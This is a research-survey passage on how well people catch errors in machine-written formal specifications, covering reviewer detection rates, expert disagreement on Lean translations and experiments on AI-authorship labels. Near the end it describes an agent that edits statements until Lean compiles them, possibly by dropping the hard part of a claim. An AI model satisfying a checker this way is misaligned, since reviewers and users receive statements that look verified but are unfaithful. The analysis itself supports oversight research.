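Some user studies measure perceived quality rather than error detection. In *SpecSyn*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 17 graduate students trained in ACSL, the annotation language for C, rate 70 specifications from 1 to 5. These covered 14 functions, each with specifications from four tools and a human-written reference. The average rating for how well the specifications captured the program's intended behaviour was 4.07 for Ma and colleagues' own tool, 3.95 for the human-written references and 3.92 for SpecGen, an older tool. These differences were not significant.

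The study by Ma and colleagues gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate, because nobody had to mark any specification as wrong. Ma and colleagues conclude that their specifications are meaningful to people as well as verifiable. They may be right, but the ratings may also be insensitive to missing conditions. In mechanical tests on the full benchmark with GPT-5, the new tool's output covered 76% of the human-written conditions and SpecGen's covered 60%, yet the students rated both about as highly as the originals. The gap may have been smaller on the 14 functions the students rated, because Ma and colleagues chose them from those that every tool could handle.

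Faria and colleagues ran a usability study in which seven master's students completed Dafny verification tasks with and without an AI tool. The study measured success, time and satisfaction. The tasks included test assertions that only a correct specification could satisfy, so the students didn't have to judge for themselves whether a contract was faithful.

### How many errors remain after review

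Suppose a model writes 400 statements, of which 100 are wrong and 300 are faithful, and users discard every statement a reviewer rejects. The table applies the rates from the two 2026 studies to this case.

| | Programmers judging postconditions | Students judging their own steps |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 49% | 83% |
| Faithful statements accepted | 74% | 87% |
| Wrong statements accepted | 51 | 17 |
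| Faithful statements accepted | 222 | 261 |
| **Share of accepted statements that are wrong** | **51 of 273 (19%)** | **17 of 278 (6%)** |
| Faithful statements rejected | 78 | 39 |

Reviewers who perform as well as the programmers reduce the share of wrong statements only from 25% to 19%, and they discard 78 faithful statements while removing 49 wrong ones. Reviewers who perform as well as the students reduce the share to 6%.

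In general, with *p* for the share wrong before review and *D* and *F* for the detection and false-alarm rates, the share still wrong among accepted statements is

*p*(1 − *D*) / [*p*(1 − *D*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*)].

If 5% of statements are wrong before review, about 3.5% of those accepted would be wrong at the programmers' rates and 1% at the students'. If half are wrong before review, the figures are 41% and 16%.

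When errors are rare, most rejections are false alarms. In the LeanSide sessions, about 3.5% of steps were unfaithful. If the students' rates applied to every step, they would have objected to about 33 unfaithful steps and 145 faithful ones. False alarms are tolerable when an objection takes one more click, but less so when a team has to go back and rework a specification.

The two columns measure different skills. The programmers judged whole postconditions in Python. Half of these were incorrect, and the "correct" ones included some that were too weak. The students judged single steps of their own proofs and saw few errors. Neither group read formal statements in Lean, Isabelle, Dafny or Verus directly, so the calculation illustrates what such rates would mean but doesn't predict the result of any particular audit.

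People catch some errors much less often than others, so an average detection rate can overstate how much a second reviewer would help. If two reviewers each had an independent 49% chance of catching any given mistake, both would miss about 26% of mistakes. But 90% of the programmers who saw the wrong postcondition for `common` accepted it, so two of them chosen at random would both have missed it about 81% of the time.

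## How far do expert reviewers agree on machine-written Lean statements?

In several projects, mathematicians who can read Lean have graded machine-written statements. Researchers then treat these verdicts as correct when they score translation models and automatic checkers. But the experts disagree on a fair share of statements, and Lean has since shown that some of the verdicts they agreed on were wrong.

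### Three reviewers and a ten-point scale

The most detailed record comes from *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhang from the Isabelle study). An agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. The agent could look up names in Mathlib, get a draft from a specialised model, and read Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 198 of the translations (87.2%). Two language-model judges then graded each accepted translation for faithfulness from 0 to 10, and a translation passed if both gave it at least 9. Of the original 227 statements, 131 (57.7%) had translations that passed.

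The remaining 67 translations compiled but failed the earlier grading. Three blinded reviewers with graduate training in mathematics or computer science graded them again using the same scale and pass mark. By majority vote, they confirmed 54 as real errors and judged the other 13 faithful.

One of the confirmed errors is in a theorem about when a complex function g has a logarithm. A condition in the source is that g sends every loop in its domain to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. In the Lean version, the condition is only that for every loop in the domain, some loop at the matching point can shrink. This second loop doesn't have to be the image of the first under g, so a loop that stays at one point always works, and the condition is always true. The reviewers gave this translation scores of 5, 4 and 3.

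A fourth reviewer, working alone, graded a random sample of 70 translations that had passed both judges and confirmed 67 as faithful. Together, the two audits imply that about 30% of the agent's translations that compiled were unfaithful, and that about 61% of all 227 attempts produced a faithful statement.

To measure agreement on a more typical mix, the three reviewers also graded 59 translations that a different system, Aristotle, produced from randomly chosen statements. Pairs of reviewers agreed on between 75.9% and 91.1% of these. Six of the 59 didn't compile, and the scoring rule counted those as unfaithful whatever grade a reviewer gave, so some of the agreement was automatic.

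Pairs of reviewers agreed less often on the translations that a judge had already rejected, giving the same verdict on 69.6% to 74.6% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only between 0.12 and 0.27. Kappa tends to be low when most items belong to one class, as they did here. Even so, the published figures imply that all three reviewers gave the same verdict on only 36 of the 63 rejected translations they all graded.

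Some reviewers could simply be stricter than others, but the counts don't fit that explanation:

| | Accepted from the agent's 67 rejected translations | Accepted from Aristotle's 59 translations |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 2 | 22 of 67 (33%) | 36 of 58 (62%) |
| Reviewer 3 | 18 of 67 (27%) | 51 of 59 (86%) |
| Reviewer 4 | 8 of 62 (13%) | 46 of 56 (82%) |

Reviewer 2 was the most lenient of the three on the first set and the strictest on the second, so a fixed difference in standards cannot by itself explain their disagreement.

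Reviewers 3 and 4, the pair with 91.1% agreement, are authors of the study, and both reported a little help from language models. Reviewer 2 is an outside volunteer who reported none. Reviewers 3 and 4 may have agreed more because they understood the grading scale in the same way or because they had similar help, but three reviewers are too few to tell.

These audits cover only GPT-5.2's agent and Aristotle. Zhang and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on the same statements, without tools. Astra's translations compiled 94% of the time and Opus's 96%, and GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the statements for each model. No human has audited these translations. If the newer models' errors are rarer and subtler, experts may agree about them even less.

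### Verdicts that Lean overturned

Item B-081, one of the Aristotle translations, comes from a textbook chapter on sequences and series. Reviewers 3 and 4 gave it 10, and both language-model judges had also passed it. Reviewer 2 gave it 5 but was outvoted.

The source assumes that a series converges in the usual sense, meaning that the running totals b₀, b₀ + b₁, b₀ + b₁ + b₂ and so on approach some number t. The Lean version uses a stronger assumption, `HasSum b t`, although it looks like a direct translation of "b has sum t". Mathlib's `HasSum` requires the total to approach t however the terms are ordered. For real numbers, this happens only if the series converges absolutely, meaning that the sum of the terms' absolute values is also finite.

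Many series converge without converging absolutely. For example, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges to the natural logarithm of 2, but the sum of its absolute values, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, grows without limit. The Lean theorem is too weak because it leaves out series like this one, which the source covers.

A later check in Lean showed that Reviewer 2 was right: the `HasSum` assumption implies absolute summability, which the source doesn't assume. Zhang and colleagues report the error but keep the majority's label in their main results. Trying to prove the theorem probably wouldn't have exposed the error, because the stronger assumption only makes the proof easier.

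Lean also refuted two of the 13 translations that the agent had rejected but the majority had accepted. One omits the hypothesis a ≤ b, without which the statement is false. The other requires an isomorphism between a group and the integers modulo 2p under multiplication. Those integers form a cyclic group under addition, but they aren't a group under multiplication because 0 has no inverse. No group can satisfy the requirement, so the statement is false for cyclic groups.

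Across both sets, the majority accepted 60 translations, and at least 3 of those acceptances (5%) were mistakes. The true share may be higher. When Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol re-examined 11 of the 13 accepted translations in the agent's set, 2 (18%) turned out to be wrong. But those 11 were unusually doubtful cases, because a judge had already rejected them.

*ProofPatch* searched for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses in 1,527 labelled statements, most of them from ProofNetVerif, the set of model-written translations of ProofNet exercises. It flagged 47, of which 45 were labelled unfaithful. The other two count as false alarms in the published precision of 0.96, but they are unfaithful statements that were mislabelled as faithful.

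Both statements translate an exercise from Ireland and Rosen's number theory textbook: if n is not prime, then n divides (n − 1)!, except when n = 4. The Lean versions are false because they allow n = 0. Lean evaluates 0 − 1 as 0 and 0! as 1, and 0 does not divide 1. ProofNetVerif's reference formalization excludes n = 0. The same annotator made both labelling passes and didn't catch the problem on the second.

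In the same experiment, this mechanical evidence flagged only 5% to 8% of the statements labelled unfaithful, so the number of overturned verdicts is a minimum count of the wrong ones. The `HasSum` example also shows that some errors are found only if somebody suspects a particular definition and checks it in Lean.

### Disagreement and oversight

When two experts disagree, one may have missed something, or both may have seen the same things and judged them differently. A practical way to tell which is to ask whether the reviewer would change the verdict after learning the relevant fact.

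One exercise says that if a nonempty set of real matrices is closed under products and inverses, it contains the identity matrix. The reviewers gave the Lean version 10, 5 and 2. In Mathlib every matrix has an "inverse", and for a matrix that can't be inverted it is the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every hypothesis, yet it doesn't contain the identity. The two reviewers who rejected the translation had noticed this. Reviewer 2, who gave it 10, had presumably overlooked it, and it's hard to imagine anyone defending that grade after seeing the counterexample. (This is the same reviewer who was right about `HasSum`.)

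Another exercise asks for a proof that the map from a group G to G × H that sends x to (x, 1) is an injective homomorphism. The Lean version says only that Mathlib's version of this map is injective:

```
Function.Injective (MonoidHom.inl G H)
```

Every member of the type of `MonoidHom.inl` is a homomorphism, so the half of the claim that says the map is a homomorphism holds automatically. Reviewers graded the statement 7, 10 and 6. They disagreed about whether a property counts as stated when the type guarantees it. No check in Lean could settle that, because Lean would only confirm facts that both sides already accept.

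Reviewers can also disagree because the source statement is faulty. Zhang and colleagues flag 18 of the 227 statements as false, missing context or using an undefined term. One example is the statement that two continuous functions from X to Y are equal if they agree on a dense subset and X is Hausdorff, meaning that distinct points have disjoint neighbourhoods. The condition should be on Y, so a literal translation is false and a corrected one departs from the text. Reviewers who prioritize fidelity to the text will disagree with those who prioritize correct mathematics, even if they all read the Lean code perfectly.

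The pass mark creates some of the disagreement. Two reviewers can see the same small mismatch, but one who gives the translation an 8 counts as rejecting it and one who gives it a 9 counts as accepting it. Two of the agent's translations that the majority rejected received an 8 from two of the three reviewers.

Zhang and colleagues don't sort all their split verdicts into oversights and disputes, so the proportions are unknown, but the cases they describe include several of each. The distinction affects how a project should respond, because a clearer rule about types or faulty sources would resolve many of the disputes but wouldn't have helped anyone notice what `HasSum` means.

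### Audits that report only a total

Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Lean*, built a system that turns whole research papers into Lean and ran it on 20 papers in mathematical optimization. Every project compiled, with no gaps in the proofs. Four experts in optimization, all with experience of large Lean projects, then compared the statements with the papers. Each expert reviewed five papers and cross-checked five that a colleague had reviewed. They judged 21 of 494 items unfaithful, and these came from 7 of the papers.

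(The figures for individual papers add up to 24 unfaithful items out of 497. There are 494 Lean files, so the published total probably counts files instead of items. The rate is between 4% and 5% either way.)

One of the errors had also passed the system's own semantic check. According to the source, the solutions of a certain mathematical system converge in a strong sense if a condition called the Kadec–Klee property holds. The Lean theorem omits the solutions and has this property as both its hypothesis and its conclusion, so its whole proof is `id`, the function that returns its input unchanged.

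Three papers account for 17 of the 24 errors, and 13 papers have none. The system may have made more errors on those three, or their reviewers may have read more closely. Bai and colleagues don't report which experts reviewed which papers, so outsiders can't tell the two explanations apart. They did set a rule for one common dispute. A translation may restore an assumption if the rest of the paper supports it, but may not add an unsupported one that narrows the claim.

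*LEAN-GAP* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an ongoing project to translate the exercises in Dummit and Foote's graduate algebra textbook into Lean, with 430 of 1,966 finished. Models wrote many of the first drafts. A contributor then checked or rewrote each statement, and a second mathematician, the maintainer, compared it with the exercise before it entered the dataset. Lee and colleagues call this verification the most time-consuming step, though they give no hours. One hand-written draft, for the inverse of a product a₁a₂…aₙ, multiplied the inverses in the original order, when the point of the exercise is that the order reverses. Claude Opus 4.7 spotted the mistake.

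The textbook audit for *M2F*, by contrast, led to no edits. Its checklist covered the order of quantifiers, side conditions, the strength of the conclusion, and any assumptions that the Lean version had added or dropped. The two textbooks contain 838 proof targets, and about 40 would have been wrong if the error rate had been the same as in *Paper2Lean*. Even a reviewer with a one-in-ten chance of catching each error would have had less than a 2% chance of missing them all. Either the statements were much better than those in *Paper2Lean*, or the audit was very lenient or very cursory. There is no record of the individual verdicts to help determine which.

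Later evidence makes the first explanation less likely. Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, used language-model judges to examine the released output of *M2F*, their own system and a third system. They report the same faults in all three: statements that omit part of a multi-part result, extra hypotheses that weaken a theorem, and restrictions on parameters. This doesn't directly contradict the audit, because a language model made the judgments and the released files contain many declarations that weren't proof targets. But the *M2F* reviewer's checklist specifically included extra hypotheses.

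### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

When two people review the same statements independently, the overlap between their finds says something about the errors that neither found. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way and call it capture–recapture. If one reviewer finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same, then the second reviewer caught *m* of the *a* errors already known. Assuming that rate holds for all errors, the total is about

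*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*.

The estimated total number of errors depends heavily on how many both reviewers found. Suppose that, of the 21 errors the *Paper2Lean* reviewers found, the first reviewer found 18 and the second found 15, with 12 in common. The estimated total would be 22.5, so they would have missed one or two. If each had instead found 12, with only 3 in common, the total found would still be 21, but the estimate would be 48.

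Neither *Paper2Lean* nor *LEAN-GAP* reports separately what the first and second reviewers found, so nobody can make this calculation for either paper. *ProofLoom* (2026), a system for translating research on stochastic optimization, has an expert and a language model rate each result independently, but a second expert then concentrates on the cases where they disagree. This saves expert time but leaves in place any error that both the first expert and the model missed.

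The published counts in *Beyond Compilation* do allow the calculation for Aristotle's translations. Reviewer 2 rejected 22 of 58, Reviewer 3 rejected 8, and they agreed on 44, which is possible only if Reviewer 2 rejected everything that Reviewer 3 did. Without the six that didn't compile, the verdicts are:

| | Reviewer 3 rejects | Reviewer 3 accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer 2 rejects** | 2 | 14 |
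| **Reviewer 2 accepts** | 0 | 36 |

The formula gives 16 × 2 / 2 = 16 errors. Reviewer 2 found all 16, which would mean that the reviewers together missed none. This estimate is very unreliable. Only two cases support the inference that Reviewer 2 catches every error. The formula also requires the reviewers' chances of catching an error to be unrelated, but both are more likely to catch obvious errors, which pushes the estimate down.

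More fundamentally, the formula treats every rejection as a real error. The majority backed at most 6 of Reviewer 2's 16 rejections, and a later check in Lean supported the one about `HasSum`. At least nine are still unsupported and could be false alarms, stricter readings or errors that the other reviewers missed.

Leaving aside the disputed homomorphism, the majority in the same table rejected five translations that compiled, and Lean showed that a sixth was wrong. Reviewer 3 caught two of these six, which is a very small sample. Reviewer 3 still agreed with the majority on most of the 59 translations, because most of them were faithful.

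## Do people review less carefully when an AI wrote the text?

Reviewers miss many errors in machine-written statements, and one suspected reason is that they defer to the machine. Kaufman and Murali raised this possibility but could not test it because they had no human-written postconditions for comparison. Experiments on ordinary program code come closer to testing it, though none used a formal specification. In most of them, telling reviewers that a machine wrote the code barely changed their verdicts, and in some it made them look at the code for longer.

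### Trusting machines too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. It can lead to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a misformalization because a language-model judge rated it faithful. They make an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning, for example by missing a misformalization that no tool flagged. Complacency is a related lapse in which people stop monitoring a machine closely, usually because they are busy with something else.

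Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias. They found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and can't be cured by simple practice. Automation bias also affects both groups, whether they work alone or in teams, and they concluded that training and instructions can't prevent it. If the same is true of reviewing formal statements, telling auditors to take extra care with machine-written ones won't help much.

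This may not be true of auditors, though. The review covers automated systems and decision aids, which typically advise or assist people with their own tasks. Auditors have the task of judging the machine's work, which may make them more careful.

People can also trust machines too little and reject automation that would have helped them. Researchers call this disuse, and in a review it would show up as false alarms. Both tendencies appear in earlier research on automated program repair, in which a tool proposes a fix for a bug. *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020) cites a study which found that inexperienced programmers trusted machine-made fixes more than human ones, while experts were less willing to accept them.

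### What an experiment would have to measure

To isolate the effect of believing that an AI wrote a text, researchers have to show people the same text, labeled at random as human-written or AI-written, and count the errors they catch. If the texts differ, their quality could also affect the count. Trust ratings can't replace the count, because a reviewer may distrust a statement and still not find what is wrong with it.

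The false-alarm rate, the share of faithful statements that reviewers reject, matters too, because reviewers can catch more errors simply by rejecting more statements. Suppose they catch 50% of wrong statements and reject 25% of faithful ones when they believe a person wrote them, but catch 60% and reject 40% when they believe a machine did. They have become stricter, but they haven't necessarily read more carefully. Rejecting at random a fifth of the statements they would otherwise have accepted would produce the same increases.

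### Labels on code

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to this design, reported in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*. They asked 385 participants to review a code change and accept or reject a suggested revision. The code was either simple or complex, and the suggestion was labeled as written by either a human or an AI. Some suggestions were correct and others incorrect, so the experiment covers the rates of both missed errors (accepting an incorrect suggestion) and false alarms (rejecting a correct one).

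Participants accepted incorrect suggestions significantly more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically significant effect on their decisions, and it did not clearly matter more for complex code.

This result doesn't rule out a modest effect. If each participant judged one suggestion and half the suggestions were incorrect, about 96 people per label judged an incorrect one. With groups that size, an experiment has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points, but less than a 30% chance of detecting a difference of 10.

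A larger experiment also found no effect, though on a less useful outcome. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 software engineers at Microsoft each review the same four pieces of code. The message attached to each piece ended by stating whether AI had helped generate the code. This label made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or its author, or to the number of comments reviewers left. Reviewers rated authors labeled as using AI 0.03 standard deviations less competent (95% confidence interval from 0.13 lower to 0.06 higher).

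Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, eight in all, but Butler and colleagues don't report how many the reviewers found. It may be possible to work out the number from their data, because reviewers attached comments to particular lines. Some participants left no comments, even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began to require at least one.

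It is also unclear how many participants noticed the AI label. In the optional feedback, 12% of the responses about AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 3% for the other code. Butler and colleagues did find that reviewers rated identical code and its author more highly when the author was labelled a principal engineer rather than a junior one. However, the job title appeared at the top of the page beside a name and photo, while the AI label was one sentence in a message, so the difference between the two results may partly reflect where the labels were.

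Other studies have found that people think less of those who use AI. Butler and colleagues cite an experiment by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. The lower ratings came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves, whereas 98% of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code. Butler and colleagues also cite thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, even when they had used it only for proofreading. All of these results are about reputation, and a reviewer's opinion of an author is weak evidence of whether the reviewer will find a bug.

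Huang and colleagues measured the decisions of 37 computer science students as they reviewed pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, in a brain scanner. The researchers showed each student 60 pull requests for 25 seconds apiece and randomly attributed each request to a man, a woman or a machine. All but one of the students completed the session.

| Attributed to | Accepted | Average time |
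|---|---|---|
| A woman | 84.4% | 20.8 seconds |
| A man | 79.7% | 21.7 seconds |
| A machine | 78.0% | 21.7 seconds |

Huang and colleagues conclude that people are less likely to accept changes by machines. The differences among the three labels (man, woman and machine) are statistically significant overall, but mostly because participants accepted changes attributed to women more often. With about 570 decisions per label, the 1.7-point gap between men and machines could easily be chance. The study also doesn't establish whether participants were right to accept or reject a change, so it measures their willingness to accept changes rather than their ability to detect errors.

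### Where reviewers look

Eye tracking can reveal changes in attention that don't show up in reviewers' verdicts. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, gave ten students six bug fixes each and randomly credited three to a repair tool and three to an invented programmer. Accuracy, time and acceptance didn't differ significantly between the labels, but with only 60 reviews, the study could have detected only a very large effect. The students did spend more time on the code when they thought a person had written the fix, and more time on the tests when they thought a machine had.

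Looking at the tests is a reasonable way to review a bug fix. The equivalent for a formal specification would be to look at the proof or the verifier's report, neither of which shows whether the specification matches what people intended. Nobody has checked whether auditors' attention shifts to the proof or report, but if it does, they could spend just as long on a review and be less likely to notice that the specification is wrong.

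In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four Python files, two of which had one or two passages labelled as written by a fictional AI tool. People had actually written all the code before October 2021. Some participants saw a given passage with the label, and others saw the same passage without it.

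Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at passages labelled as AI-written, with the largest difference for more complex code. If the label had made them complacent, they would have been expected to spend less time. Their eyes jumped about the same distance with or without the label, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as equally thorough reading. However, the label also highlighted the passage and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it, and 14 participants used the prompt in their review, either as a requirement to check against or as background. Some of the extra time may therefore have gone into comparing the code with the prompt. That would be encouraging for formal statements, because auditing them requires comparing them with their source.

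Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files but chose not to measure whether participants found them. They cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which reviewers who looked longer at buggy code tended to find more bugs. A label didn't cause the longer looks in that study, so the correlation doesn't show that a label would help reviewers find more bugs.

Tang and colleagues (2024) did report better results in a small experiment. They had 28 students check and repair code written by a language model, and told only some of them where it came from. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), those who knew searched and verified more, and their mental workload rose. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that disclosure also improved some measures of performance. The students were repairing short pieces of code, which gives people more opportunity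 to discover an error than a review in which they only accept or reject.

### What reviewers say they do

Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. About 65% said they initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
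|---|---|---|
| Would block approval if doubts remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Consider their own reasoning through critical cases to be sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would pause the review because ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

If reviewers behaved this way, they would catch more errors in AI-written code and also reject more good code. But the answers to this survey may reflect what people think they ought to do more than what they actually do. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a similar survey, warns that asking about human and AI authors side by side may have influenced the answers, and that its respondents were recalling changes that differed in quality and risk.

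People are also poor judges of their own behaviour. In Khojah and colleagues' study, 20 of 32 participants said the label hadn't changed their criteria, although on average participants looked longer at labelled code. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, participants admitted to a bias against machines but not to a gender bias, although gender affected their decisions more.

Studies of real projects give mixed evidence. Rahman and colleagues cite one study in which many pull requests by AI agents received no human review, and people often spent their time directing the agent instead of inspecting its code. Another study, of 278,790 review conversations, found that AI-written code went through more rounds of review than human-written code. Neither finding isolates the effect of authorship, because AI-written code may need more rounds if it is worse, and people may skip reviewing trivial changes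 whoever wrote them.

### A human name may lower people's guard

An experiment on arguments found a much larger effect than any of the code experiments, in an unexpected direction. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 members of the American public to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see either the same label on every comment or no label. The comments were the same in every condition.

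| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Sound comments received an average rating of 3.84, with little difference between labels. People rated fallacious comments about 1.3 points lower than sound ones when they thought they were reading an AI's work, but only about half a point lower when they thought it was a human's. The two groups with the more human labels also finished about three minutes sooner, in a session of under half an hour. All groups were about equally confident.

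Participants were no stricter when text had the AI label than when it had no label, but a label crediting a human with the main role did change their judgements. They were lay readers with no stake in the result, and a news comment is very different from a line of Dafny, so the size of the effect probably won't carry over to specifications. The pattern still matters because machine-written specifications often reach reviewers under a person's name, as when a developer asks a model for a contract, reads it over and submits it in a pull request.

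Butler and colleagues found a similar effect for job titles, with reviewers rating identical code about 0.15 standard deviations higher when it was attributed to a principal engineer. If a senior colleague submits a specification that a model wrote, the colleague's name may reduce scrutiny more than the model's involvement does. That is a guess, since neither experiment counted missed errors in specifications.

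### Working with an assistant

People who write with an AI's help differ from reviewers because they end up judging work that is partly their own. The best-known early result is from a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which 47 people worked on security-related programming tasks. According to a summary by Rahman and colleagues, those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more confident that it was secure. The experiment can't separate poor suggestions from poor checking, because the two groups had different code to check as well as a different source for it, though it is often cited as evidence of overtrust. The assistant was also several generations behind current models.

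In a later experiment, described in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code that someone else had written, either from scratch or starting from an automated review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that the automated reviews redirected the developers' attention and increased the number of minor problems they found, but not the number of serious ones. The reviews also didn't save time or raise the developers' confidence. Developers who follow a machine's comments can miss other problems because they give them less attention, but the 2026 summary doesn't suggest that these developers found fewer serious problems than they would have alone.

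*Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025) comes closest to answering this question for formal specifications. Students used ChatGPT to write specifications in the B-Method, a formal language for developing software. The study compared their confidence in a specification with its actual correctness, and examined how much of that confidence came from using the assistant. The students were judging specifications they had written with help, so the study can't show how they would have judged the same specification if it had been attributed to a different author.

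### The "verified" mark

Unlike ordinary code, formal statements often reach reviewers with a report that a machine has proved something about them. The report can be true and still reassure people about the wrong thing. For example, *AuXSpec* (2026) trains models to write program specifications in two forms, a logical postcondition and one that can be run on examples. A theorem states that the two forms agree.

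Human review and theorem proving found 14 wrong specifications among its 300 test problems. For 9 of these, someone had already proved that the two forms agreed, and only the later human review revealed the error. The proofs could not reveal these errors because both forms contained the same mistake. In the largest-element example, a postcondition that describes the smallest element agrees with a program that tests for the smallest element.

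A "verified" mark on those nine specifications would have been accurate, but a reviewer could easily have read it as a sign that the specification was right. *AuXSpec* doesn't test whether reviewers check less carefully when they see such a mark. In the LeanSide sessions, most of the students' misses were on steps that the system had marked green. This looks like complacency, but it involves only three cases, and the students had a good reason to turn first to the steps with error messages, since those needed work.

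Some practitioners seem to discount this kind of evidence. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, respondents were less likely to consider test coverage sufficient for AI-written code than for human-written code. A proof may be harder to discount than a test suite because it covers every input. Readers need to know what was proved to see why that isn't enough.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied the authorship label on a formal specification and measured how many errors reviewers caught. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers would collect English requirements and write or choose two formal versions of each, one faithful and one wrong, preferably using errors that models have actually made. Each reviewer would see one version of each requirement, randomly labeled as written by a person or a model, so that every version appeared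 under both labels across reviewers. Independently of the label, half of the specifications would carry a "verified" mark. Every specification would need to come with a program that verifies against it, so that the mark was never false.

Reviewers who rejected a specification would have to say what was wrong with it, so that rejecting an incorrect specification for a mistaken reason wouldn't count as a detection. Afterwards, the researchers would ask reviewers who had written each specification, to check whether they had noticed the label. A third group that saw no label would be useful, but its results would be harder to interpret because many reviewers now assume a model wrote whatever they are reading.

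The number of reviewers needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a fall in the detection rate from 50% to 40%, they would need about 385 judgements of wrong specifications under each label. That would take 77 reviewers if each saw ten wrong specifications, five under each label. Finding a fall from 50% to 45% would take more than 300 reviewers. These figures are rough because they treat all judgements as independent. Only a handful of experts have graded Lean statements so far, so the first such experiment would probably have to use programmers and Dafny or Python.

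Making the conditions realistic would take more time. If half of the specifications are wrong, reviewers soon learn to be suspicious and are unlikely to become complacent. If only one in ten is wrong, each reviewer has to read 100 specifications to see ten errors, which would take nearly three hours even at 100 seconds each. Reviewers would also need other work competing for their attention, because Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency under those conditions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends using a team's actual tools and review queue to compare reviews when AI authorship is disclosed with reviews when it isn't. A company could do this by planting a few wrong specifications among the real ones, provided it removed them before anyone relied on them.

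An easier first step would be to repeat Kaufman and Murali's experiment with the existing materials, but tell participants that a person had written half of the postconditions. The original produced about 720 usable judgements, so a repeat of the same size would give about 180 judgements of incorrect postconditions for each label. That is enough to detect a difference of about 15 percentage points between the labels, so the repeat would detect a strong automation bias but could miss a mild one.

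## Does machine authorship change the errors and the workload?

Believing that a machine wrote a text seems to change reviewers' verdicts very little. Machine authorship could still make review harder, because the way models produce statements affects which mistakes reach reviewers and how much they have to read.

### Editing until Lean accepts the statement

The agent that Zhang and colleagues built for *Beyond Compilation* writes a Lean statement, submits it to Lean and edits it in response to the error messages, for up to 24 steps. A run normally ends the first time Lean accepts the statement. The prompt also includes an instruction to check the statement's meaning, but the program doesn't enforce it. Lean's error messages are about names and types, so deleting the difficult part of a claim removes an error message just as well as expressing that part correctly.

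Example A-005, the theorem about when a complex function g has a logarithm, shows what can go missing. The agent's version of the requirement that g send every loop to one that can shrink without crossing zero was:

```
∀ x : ↑Z, ∀ γ : Path x x,
  ∃ γ₀ : Path (g x) (g x),
    Path.Homotopic γ₀ (Path.refl _)
```

The condition has a second fault besides the missing link between `γ₀` and `γ`. Its paths lie in the whole complex plane, where every loop can shrink to a point, so the condition would always be true even if `γ₀` were the image of `γ`. A reviewer who repaired only one fault would still be left with a condition that is always true. Without a working condition, the theorem reduces to the claim that g has a logarithm whenever it is never zero, which is false for g(z) = z on the plane without the origin.

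The faithful version is awkward to write. The code has to construct the image of `γ`, which Lean accepts only with a proof that g is continuous along `γ`, and it needs another proof that the image stays away from zero. Leaving the image out avoids both proofs. That may be why the agent left it out, but Zhang and colleagues print only the finished code, so this is a guess. The result still mentions loops, g and shrinking, so a reviewer who checks it against the source phrase by phrase will find something to match each phrase.

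To see how much each tool contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on the same 227 statements with every combination of the agent's three tools. The same two language-model judges graded whatever compiled.

| | Compiled | Passed both judges | Compiled but failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| Lean feedback only | 203 | 127 | 76 |

Averaged over all the combinations, feedback raised the share of statements that compiled by 49.3 percentage points, but 22.1 of those points were statements the judges rejected. People who checked the rejections for the version with all three tools confirmed only about four in five, so the share of the gain that comes from wrong statements is probably nearer 40% than 45%.

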